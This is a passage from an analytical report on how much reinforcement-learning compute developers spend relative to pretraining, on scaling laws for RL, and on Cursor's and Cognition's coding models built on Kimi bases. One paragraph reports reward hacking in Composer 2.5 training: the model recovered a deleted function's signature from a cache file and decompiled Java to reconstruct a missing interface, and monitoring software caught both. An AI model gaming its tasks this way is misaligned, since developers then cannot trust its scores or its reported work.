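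Cursor gave a more precise share for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. Its product page, *Composer*, attributes 85% of the model's compute to "additional training and RL". The starting model was again Kimi K2.5, so if its 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP is the other 15%, the total is about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP and Cursor's part is about 3.4 × 10^25. Cursor's part again includes continued pretraining, which *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions among the stages. It is unclear whether the 85% also includes the training Cursor had already done for Composer 2. If it does, Cursor had added roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP since March.

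The chart on Cursor's page also suggests that Cursor calculated the base in FLOP from Moonshot's token counts, which makes the chip-time reading less likely, at least for Composer 2.5. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads the chart as giving 7.5% each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. The FLOP formula would also split the base almost exactly in half, because the token counts for the two stages are 15.5 trillion and 15.7 trillion.

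### Has RL caught up, as Epoch AI forecast?

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that RL would reach the compute of the largest training runs within about a year, probably by 2026, if developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every three to five months, as OpenAI had between o1 and o3. Growth in RL compute would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole, because RL can't grow faster than the total for long once it makes up most of it.

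The largest training runs at the time took more than 10^26 FLOP. That is about 170 times Erdil's estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1, or slightly more than two tenfold steps. At three to five months per step, reinforcement-learning compute would close that gap in 7 to 11 months. Starting from the upper limit for R1-Zero, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, it would take 9 to 14 months. Even a large error in the starting point shifts the date by only a few months, as long as the tenfold steps continue.

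The forecast has two possible meanings that are worth separating. RL could match the pretraining of the same model, or it could match the largest training run in the world. The figures so far are:

| Model | RL or further training compared with the base's pretraining | Amount (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.75% of chip time, RL only | at most 1.3 × 10^23 | Disclosed; FLOP calculated |
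| Grok 4, July 2025 | About equal, RL only, unit unclear | Unknown | Company's launch claims |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Over 10% of cost, all post-training | Around 3 × 10^23 or more, if the share of FLOP was similar | Disclosed; FLOP calculated |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | About 3 times, including continued pretraining | 1.8 × 10^25 | Employee's post; FLOP calculated |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | About 5.7 times, including continued pretraining | 3.4 × 10^25 | Disclosed share; FLOP calculated |

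In the first sense, RL compute has matched or passed pretraining compute in some models. It very probably exceeds the base's pretraining in Cursor's recent models, and it may have matched pretraining in Grok 4, at least in chip time. DeepSeek's RL compute had reached only about a tenth of its pretraining compute by the end of 2025. Cursor's ratios are high partly because its base took fairly little compute to pretrain. The same 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP would be only about a third of a 10^26-FLOP pretraining run.

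In the second sense, no published figure shows that the forecast came true. Composer 2.5 is the largest case whose compute outsiders can calculate, and Cursor's part of it is about a third of 10^26 FLOP, less than the largest runs of a year earlier. Grok 4 might have come closer. If its pretraining took 10^26 FLOP and its RL had equal chip time, RL would have used between 1.4 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's efficiency ranges. The forecast would hold at the upper end of that range but not at the lower end.

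It is also unclear whether the tenfold steps continued. Grok 4 fits the pattern, since it came about five months after Grok 3. DeepSeek's share of pretraining cost rose somewhat less than threefold in the eleven months between R1-Zero and the 10% mark for V3.2. Cursor's part roughly doubled in the two months or so between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, though some training may be counted twice. Neither increase is tenfold, but both companies had far fewer chips than the largest laboratories.

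The newest evidence on those laboratories is indirect. At Cornell in November 2026, Lambert cited an estimate that post-training now takes most of a frontier laboratory's compute. This fits the forecast, but the estimate came from outside the laboratories and depends on what counts as post-training. According to the title of Epoch AI's cost study, final training runs account for only a minority of developers' spending on research compute. The study's examples include two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A laboratory could therefore use most of its research compute for RL experiments even if the RL run for its released model was smaller than that model's pretraining run.

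A firmer answer would require information that the leading developers don't publish. Applying the formulas to a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI would take its active parameters, pretraining tokens and rollout tokens. We would also need to know whether the developer counts graders, discarded rollouts and the RL of any specialist models later distilled into the final one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on RL scaling "thin" and adds that RL has probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3. If so, even a correct FLOP total would understate how much more training the newer models have had.

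### Larger pretraining returns

RL's share of training compute can rise because RL grows or because pretraining stays flat, and flat pretraining may have contributed at OpenAI. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. If this outside claim is right, each larger RL run raised OpenAI's ratio of RL to pretraining compute, because the pretraining compute stayed the same. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed the problems that had held up its pretraining, which would allow both stages to grow again.

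Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a similar pause across the industry, during which developers spent heavily on experiments to find better training methods. It quotes Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, as saying a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before committing to a large run. On this account, the pause was partly preparation for larger pretraining runs. The article also says that xAI used more pretraining data for Grok 4 than anyone had used before, but that the model was not clearly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people, it reports, blamed a lack of algorithmic improvements.

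DeepSeek's change of direction is better documented. DeepSeek attributed V3.2's narrower world knowledge to its using fewer total training FLOP than the leading closed models. The next report, *DeepSeek-V4*, describes a much larger base model, V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. That comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3.

Before any post-training, V4-Pro's base model improved most over V3.2's on factual questions. Scores rose from 28.3% to 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers, and from 27.1% to 62.6% on FACTS Parametric, another test of what a model knows without looking anything up. The gains in mathematics were smaller (60.5% to 64.5% on the MATH test), and the score on one coding test fell from 63.9% to 59.2%.

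Besides using more compute, DeepSeek changed the architecture and the data, and those changes helped a good deal by themselves. The smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, less than V3, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most of the tests.

V4's post-training is harder to compare with its pretraining. Most of the RL took place in specialist models, more than ten of which DeepSeek distilled into the final one. Spending even 10% of V4-Pro's pretraining FLOP on post-training would have taken about 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times as much as the same share for V3. So RL compute can grow considerably without increasing relative to pretraining compute.

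Cursor's approach also takes more compute to repeat with a larger base model. Starting from V4-Pro, a developer would need about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP of further training to reach the 85% share that Cursor reported for Composer 2.5. There is no evidence that 85% is the right share, but the estimate illustrates how the compute needed grows with the starting model.

Cursor is now moving to pretraining. Alongside Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a "significantly larger model from scratch" with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute and a data centre with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips. If that means ten times the compute used for Composer 2.5, the new model will take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

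## What does more reinforcement learning buy, and how far does the base model limit it?

Cursor spent several times as much compute on Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot had spent pretraining it. Whether another developer would benefit from doing the same depends on how a model's scores rise as RL continues and how much the base model affects that rise. Researchers have only recently begun to measure either, mostly on models far smaller than commercial ones.

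### The S-shaped curve for a single base model

The most thorough public measurements come from Khatri and colleagues, whose experiments took more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, including one run of 100,000 hours. Most of them trained the same model, with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the share of correct attempts (the pass rate) followed an S-shaped curve. It rose slowly at first, then steeply, then hardly at all:

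R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the middle of the curve is. For the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, one set of fits gave a B of about 2. With that value, the formula gives these shares of the total gain:

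| RL compute as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.33 | 10% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |

With the same model, tasks and recipe, increasing compute beyond about ten times C_mid improves performance by almost nothing. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. A developer can therefore estimate the ceiling halfway through a run and decide whether to finish it.

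The ceiling depends on the recipe as well as the model. Generators and trainers run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by calculating the final layer at higher precision, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeats of one recipe differed by only about 0.02, so the improvement was well beyond chance. Larger batches, a different formula for updating the weights, and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, although the longer rollouts slowed early progress. Several other popular techniques mainly changed how quickly the model reached the ceiling.

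Some of the better choices looked worse in short runs. Small batches, for example, did better than large ones early but fell behind later. A newcomer that tests its methods only on short runs could therefore pick the wrong ones for a long run. The paper describes the whole recipe, so much of this knowledge is now public.

Changing the model also had a large effect. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters, was trained with ScaleRL and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Its performance ceiling was also much higher.

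### Larger models learn faster, up to a point

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied the effect of size more systematically. They used Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba that share one architecture and range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained 63 models by RL on a set of more than 50,000 mathematics problems and measured the failure rate, L, on 500 others. For a model with N parameters, they found:

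log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

E(N) sets where each model's line starts, and k is the model's learning efficiency. If k were 0.1, ten times the RL compute would cut the failure rate by about a fifth. K_max is the upper limit of k, and N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half that limit.

The team found that k rises with model size but levels off, with smaller gains beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion one because a smaller model gets through more training steps. Although increasing model size helped less at larger sizes, performance kept improving with RL compute over the range they tested. Their straight line has no ceiling, unlike the S-curve, but the two can look alike over a limited range. Khatri and colleagues tried a similar formula and found that the S-curve gave more stable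 fits.

A model's performance after RL depends on more than its size. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3 models, and the same formula fitted well. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama model peaked at about 50% on the test problems, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reached about 59%. The RL was the same, so the nine-point gap must come from what the two developers had done before RL.

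The gains were also narrow. Training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, from school problems to the AIME, but it barely helped with code or science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Khatri and colleagues, however, saw steady improvement in both mathematics and code when they trained on both together. A developer aiming for frontier-level performance would therefore probably need RL tasks in many fields.

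It might not need a huge number of tasks in each one. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated a smaller set of problems more often. Up to 25 repetitions made no significant difference, while 100 led to overfitting, in which a model gets better at its training problems but worse at new ones.

### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL is a very inefficient way to turn compute into ability. He started from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both plotted accuracy on the AIME, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, which the model uses to answer a question. The compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, but Ord measured them and found that each covered roughly a hundredfold range.

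Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added roughly half as much accuracy as the same increase in inference compute. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute, instead of 100 times. The chart OpenAI showed with o3 supports this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

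Ord then compared RL with pretraining, where each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had taken about 100 times more compute. Earlier estimates equated the gain from one generation with the gain from about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so Ord concluded that matching one GPT generation through RL alone would take about a million times more compute. This figure is the weakest part of the argument because it combines two rough conversions and extends them far beyond the measured range.

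Ord also argued that RL makes a model somewhat better at a fixed length of answer and teaches it to make good use of much longer reasoning. In an early example he analysed, the reasoning became about 30 times longer, and the extra length contributed more to the gains than the improvement at fixed length did. Unlike training, which developers pay for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost every time someone uses the model.

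Ord argues that scaling up RL had so far added little to total training compute because RL started so small. If RL grows tenfold from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total rises only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once RL equals pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before RL could no longer be scaled up without greatly increasing total compute.

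A developer that starts from a model someone else paid to pretrain never gets this bargain. RL is most of its training bill from the beginning, so ten times more RL raises that bill nearly tenfold. It does save the cost of pretraining, which for a large model exceeds the cost of RL until RL spending grows to match it.

### Replies to Ord, and the evidence from 2026

One critic objected that RL and inference are not interchangeable, because extra reasoning time helps a given model only up to some level, and more training raises that level. On this view, GPT-4 with a huge amount of inference would still not match GPT-5 with the same amount. Ord largely agreed, and said that RL's main contribution was enabling longer reasoning. They disagreed more about whether customers would pay for longer reasoning. The critic expected people to pay more because it would let models do longer and more valuable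 tasks. Ord doubted that most consumers, many of whom already paid roughly one dollar a day, would pay much more than ten times that.

Another objection concerned the cause of the shallow slope. Ord had linked it to how little information RL provides, since a long rollout may yield only a single score. But if RL only needed a constant multiple of the compute, its line would shift sideways on a logarithmic chart and keep the same slope. A changing rollout length could affect the slope. If rollouts grow in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. Ord accepted that his explanation didn't quite fit the data. The critic guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, where Ord's figures imply three times as many. That would still be a lot of compute, but it would mean three or four tenfold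 increases per GPT generation instead of six.

Others objected to comparing the two methods on the same skill, because RL may teach skills that pretraining can't. Ordinary text contains few records of someone operating software for hours and correcting mistakes along the way, so more pretraining may not teach such skills, however much compute it uses. A developer might then use most of its compute for RL even if RL were less efficient for everything that both methods can teach. Critics also pointed out that comparisons between released models combine the effects of changes in the base model, the post-training and the test conditions. And long reasoning needn't always require extra compute, because developers can collect the best results and train a later model to produce them more directly.

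The curves of Khatri and colleagues are much steeper than Ord's. With a B of 2, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes nine times the compute, rather than thousands of times. Both results could hold if OpenAI's long, shallow line is a series of shorter, steeper curves, each with a better recipe, harder tasks or longer rollouts. If so, progress through RL depends more on finding changes that raise the ceiling than on adding compute to one run.

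The 2026 evidence doesn't settle whether Ord was right. A direct test would compare versions of one model with different amounts of RL while holding the length of their reasoning fixed, and the leading developers have published very few such comparisons. Cursor's experience counts somewhat against him. It went well past the point where RL matches pretraining, then roughly doubled its training for Composer 2.5, so it evidently still found the gains worth paying for. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a penalty for unnecessarily long work, and Composer 2 used about as many tokens as other models of similar accuracy. Its gain over Kimi K2.5 on Cursor's own coding test (36.0 to 61.3) therefore didn't require unusually long reasoning. However, that gain includes the effect of continued pretraining, and Cursor started from a base that had been fairly cheap to pretrain.

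Newer models may also be able to benefit from more compute per task than they used in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes these from models that stop improving beyond that amount. Early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 probably had this limit. If such a model were trained on rollouts of up to 100,000 tokens, it would gain nothing from using a million. Tillman believes that developers began to get past this limit only within the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. If so, a developer could train on shorter, cheaper rollouts and still benefit from much longer ones in use. Ord's point about who pays would still apply, because the extra compute would move from training to use.

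### Does RL teach anything new?

If RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, the base model sets a firm limit on the result. If RL can also teach new skills, an importer has more room to catch up. Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

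pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. With 256 attempts at each, it has a 99.4% chance of solving each one. After RL, it solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%. The model can now solve fewer problems, although it is far more useful to someone who samples only one answer.

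According to Shen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when k was large, which suggested that RL mainly favours answers the base already prefers. Yuan and colleagues argued instead that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues saw evidence for both views, with sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. Khatri and colleagues mention a project called ProRL, in which about 2,000 steps of RL on a small model produced solution strategies that its base had lacked.

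Cursor's evidence comes from a commercial model, Composer 2. During the model's RL training, both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose on held-out tasks. Cursor takes this as a sign that RL increased the range of problems the model could solve. That may be right, but with only a few attempts, the best score can also rise because RL makes the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve given enough attempts. If RL raises the success rate on such a problem from 0.5% to 5% per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts rises from 4% to 34%. Yue and colleagues' result concerns much larger numbers of attempts, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Cursor's.

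Shen and colleagues trained small language models to play chess, where software can check every move, and compared the probability of the correct move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. This explains how both camps can find supporting examples. It also suggests that whether a move is "new" is partly a matter of degree, since a model will still occasionally play a move with a probability of 1%.

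With more RL, pass@16 rose quickly at first for the smallest model but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones and sometimes fell. Using the same compute for more pretraining often raised it more. RL taught the models to consider more candidate moves but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves. In this setting, then, the range of problems a model could solve came largely from pretraining.

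### A scaling law that joins pretraining and RL

Khatri and colleagues kept the base model fixed in most of their experiments. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues varied both pretraining and reinforcement learning. They used chess, which let them control the data and keep the models small. With ordinary language models, the same study would be very expensive, and nobody could say exactly which skills came from which stage.

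They first pretrained models on human games from Lichess, written as sequences of moves and drawn from a collection of 54 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles with synthetic reasoning, which listed possible continuations before choosing one. In the RL stage, a model scored 1 if it found every move of a puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The team pretrained models of ten sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, and ran RL on four of those sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million). For each of the four, they started RL from models with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations.

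The resulting law predicts R, the share of medium-hard puzzles that a model solves on one attempt:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL the RL compute. C_ref is fixed at 10^20 FLOP as a reference point. The function f gives the score at that point, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The formula is a straight-line approximation to the steep middle of the S-curve, so it has no ceiling and shouldn't be extended far beyond that range.

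Pretraining affects both terms. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after RL, and this link strengthened with more RL, from an absolute rank correlation of 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP to 0.99 at 10^20. RL therefore did not erase the differences between base models. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL (a correlation of 0.84), while model size had a weaker effect.

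The published fits allow a comparison between a weak and a strong base. The losses of 0.60 and 0.50 are hypothetical, but the coefficients are those of the study:

f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × L)

| | Weak base | Strong base |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Score after fine-tuning, before RL | 3.8% | 10.4% |
| Score after 10^20 FLOP of RL | 9.0% | 24.2% |

RL more than doubles the scores of both the weak and the strong base models, but the gap between them grows from about 7 points to 15. The strong base scores higher before any RL than the weak one does after 10^20 FLOP of it, which is more compute than the team used to pretrain any of its chess models. If the weak base's 5-point gain were spread evenly over the four tenfold increases in RL compute from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP, each increase would add about 1.3 points. At that rate, closing the 15-point gap would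 take about twelve more tenfold increases, or a trillion times more compute. Gains would stop growing at this steady rate long before then, so the estimate shows only that more RL is not a realistic way for the weak model to catch up.

Shen and colleagues could estimate where the curves would flatten only for the 20-million-parameter models, because only those trained long enough. Across ten of these models, identical except for their pretraining, the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and models with lower pretraining loss also had higher ceilings.

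Shen and colleagues also used the law to estimate the best way to divide a fixed compute budget, by predicting scores for many combinations of model size, pretraining and RL. RL's best share of the total rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for the 680-million one (RL-to-pretraining ratios of about 0.25 and 0.39). At small budgets, extra pretraining was the better use of compute because RL improved a weak base model only a little. As budgets grew, the returns to pretraining diminished and a larger share for RL became optimal. However, quite different splits gave almost the same predicted score.

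### How far the law can be trusted

The formula predicts well within the range of the experiments. When the team predicted each of the 36 runs from the other 35, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. When they predicted the largest model's runs using only those of the smaller models, the error was nearly 5 points, so the error grows even with a modest step up in model size.

Commercial models are much larger than these chess models. The biggest budget Shen and colleagues modelled was 10^21 FLOP, and Composer 2.5 took about 40,000 times as much. Chess is also much simpler than general language. Its moves need a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, every answer can be checked exactly, and playing requires no knowledge of the world. The shares of 20% and 28% are therefore weak evidence about the best split for a frontier model, and Shen and colleagues warn against using their numbers as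 predictions for language models.

The general pattern has some support outside chess. Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and applied the same fine-tuning and RL to versions saved along the way. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. In Cursor's test of continued pretraining on the small model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards in RL. Both tests were far below frontier scale, but they involved different skills, data and research groups, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to chess.

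### Working with a base someone else trained

The best shares in Shen and colleagues' law apply to a developer that pays for both pretraining and RL. A developer in a haven would start from a finished model, which may be free to download, so it would have no pretraining budget to trade against RL. Once the base is fixed, a developer can spend only on further training, and it makes sense to continue for as long as the gains are worth the money. Cursor's 85% is therefore not evidence that it used too much RL.

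The choice of base model then matters more than almost any decision about RL. With the same RL, a weaker base scores lower, and its score probably rises more slowly and levels off at a lower point. A developer that imports its base can expect to stay behind a rival that has a better one and spends the same on RL, and the chess results suggest that the gap could widen. It could still win in a particular field by training on many more tasks in that field than the rival does, roughly as Cursor did in coding.

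The importer can also improve the base model through continued pretraining before RL, as Cursor did for code. Doing this for every field would take far more data and compute, and at some point it would effectively be a pretraining run.

When a much better open-weight model appears, RL on it may soon produce a stronger model than any further RL on the old one could, as it did for Llama 4 Scout with a sixth of the compute. The importer would have to repeat the training, though it could reuse its tasks and software and fine-tune the new model on the old one's best outputs. The importer's progress would then depend on how often other developers release better models.

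## How close to the frontier have developers come from someone else's model?

The best evidence comes from two American companies that make coding tools, Cursor and Cognition. Both started from open-weight models in Moonshot's Kimi series, trained them much further with RL, and published scores from before and after that training. The strongest result so far is Cognition's SWE-2.1, from late November 2026. It scored about 6 points below the best model in Cognition's comparison on two coding tests and 16 to 22 points below it on three others. There is much less evidence for tasks other than coding.

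Both companies chose which tests to publish, often ran them in their own software, and changed several things at once rather than running a controlled experiment. Who ran a test and how they ran it therefore matter nearly as much as the score.

### How Cursor chose and trained its base

Before training Composer 2, Cursor compared three Chinese open-weight models: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the team ignored their scores as coding agents, because RL changes those abilities so much that early scores predict little. Cursor instead tested the models on factual programming questions, taken from occasions when an earlier Composer model had needed to look something up. It also tested how well they could reproduce a file after a long series of edits and predict Cursor's private code, which no outside developer could have trained on.

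Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of the factual questions, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2 68.9%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did best of the three on the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems. The choice was fairly close, so Cursor had at least one reasonable alternative.

Cursor then trained the model in two phases. During continued pretraining, it used most of the compute to train on code-heavy text in sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle large projects.

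The second phase was RL on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' agents use. The model never trained on the same task twice. When a task ran too long for the model's memory, it wrote a summary of its progress and continued from that. The final score applied to the summaries as well as the code, so training favoured summaries that kept the important details. Cursor also added smaller rewards and penalties for style, such as a penalty for leaving items on its to-do list unfinished. It sometimes added new rewards to correct habits the model developed during training, such as writing long chains of reasoning into code comments.

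For Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from the same Kimi K2.5 weights and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model being trained has to write it again, and the program's existing tests check the result. Cursor also began giving feedback on individual steps. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, the software inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point, recorded how the reminder changed the model's probabilities, and trained the model towards those probabilities without the reminder.

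The larger set of tasks also led to more reward hacking. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring software, and a developer training someone else's model this heavily would need similar monitoring.

Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi, and Moonshot confirmed the connection on 20 March only after reports had identified the base. Moonshot's post, which Willison reproduces, describes an authorised commercial partnership that gave Cursor access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Cursor has been open about the base since then. Its summary of the technical report, Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, names Kimi K2.5 in the first paragraph. But an official who relied on the launch announcement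 would not have known that Composer 2 was an imported model with further training.

### How good were the Composer models?

An AI agent consists of a model and a program, often called a harness, that gives the model its tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. The same model can score quite differently in different harnesses. Cursor's report often gives two scores for other companies' models, one from Cursor's harness and one reported by the developer.

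| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual (Cursor / developer) | Terminal-Bench (Cursor / developer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 / none | 66.5 / 75.1 |

(For Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, the first score comes from the test's official leaderboard and Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code.)

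On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists mostly of small bug fixes in open-source projects, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 did in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the Kimi K2.5 score Moonshot reported. Most of the 8.6-point gain could therefore come from the harness. The gain on Terminal-Bench, where an agent carries out varied tasks through a command line, is more convincing because it is at least 10.9 points whichever Kimi K2.5 score is used.

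The largest gain, 25 points, was on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. Its tasks are realistic in ways that public tests often aren't, with short, vague instructions and a median solution that changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests. But Cursor also trained Composer 2 in the same harness, on tasks chosen to resemble its customers' requests, so the test is a better measure of the model's usefulness inside Cursor than of its general coding ability.

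Composer 2.5 came closer to the leading models of its time. Cursor reports that it scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, between Claude Opus 4.7 (80.5%) and GPT-5.5 (77.8%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored 69.3%, almost the same as Opus (69.4%) but well below GPT-5.5 (82.7%). The Opus and GPT-5.5 scores on these public tests come from those models' developers.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis independently scored Composer 2.5 on an index of three coding tests, as reported in the newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's harness, compared with 67 for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and 65 for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, both at high reasoning settings. When Artificial Analysis ran the two rivals in Cursor's harness, they scored below Composer 2.5, so some of Composer's strength came from the fit between the model and its harness. A task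 cost $0.44 on average with Composer 2.5 in its faster mode and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

Cognition's results for Composer 2.5 were lower. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 71.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual, about 8 points below Cursor's own figure. Cursor had a strong incentive to find the best settings for its model, while Cognition, which sells a competing product, had little. On Cognition's own test, FrontierCode, Composer 2.5 scored 25.6%, compared with 38.5% for Opus 4.7 and 43.0% for GPT-5.5. The results from all three testers indicate that Composer 2.5 was close to the frontier on the kinds of coding Cursor trained it for and clearly behind on some others.

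Cursor is no longer an independent company that depends on other developers' models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in 2026, giving Cursor access to what it calls the largest fleet of AI chips in the world. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that the two companies trained their first joint model on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. The Cursor product took the name Grok Build on 30 November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

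### Cognition's gains, and Moonshot's

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, changed its base model twice within a few months. Its series of models therefore shows more clearly how much a developer depends on the outside model it starts from.

Its main test is FrontierCode, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes in detail. Each task gives an agent a real open-source project and one problem to fix. Hidden tests and criteria written by the project's maintainers determine whether the fix is good enough to accept. A solution scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or was copied from the internet. Cognition runs models in several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and its own Devin. The scores Epoch AI republishes come from Cognition, so they are not independent.

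In March 2026, Cognition was still working with an older base. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes improvements to the company's systems that allowed a hundred times more RL compute than before. The early version of SWE-1.6 scored 11% higher than its predecessor on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, but SWE-1.6 scored only 9.4% on FrontierCode 1.1.

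For its next model, SWE-1.7, Cognition switched to Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which scored 30.1% before Cognition trained it, 21 points above SWE-1.6. Cognition's own RL then added 12 points, raising the score to 42.3%. Moonshot had already given K2.7 extensive RL, so Pan and colleagues saw the further gain as evidence against a "post-training ceiling". It is good evidence that Moonshot's RL had not exhausted what the model could learn, but not that such gains can continue indefinitely.

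Cognition released SWE-1.7, its specialised model, on 8 July 2026. Eight days later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Cognition had done no work on K3, but in Cognition's later tests it scored 44.2% on FrontierCode, slightly more than SWE-1.7, and 68.5% on DeepSWE, another coding test, where SWE-1.7 scored 37.7%.

### SWE-2 and the limits of near-parity

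Cognition responded by applying RL to K3 itself and released SWE-2 on 10 September. Moonshot had promised the K3 weights by 27 July. If Cognition got them then, it produced SWE-2 in about six weeks.

Part of the aim was to make the model cheaper to use. Cognition's reward for each rollout was:

R = S − λ × C

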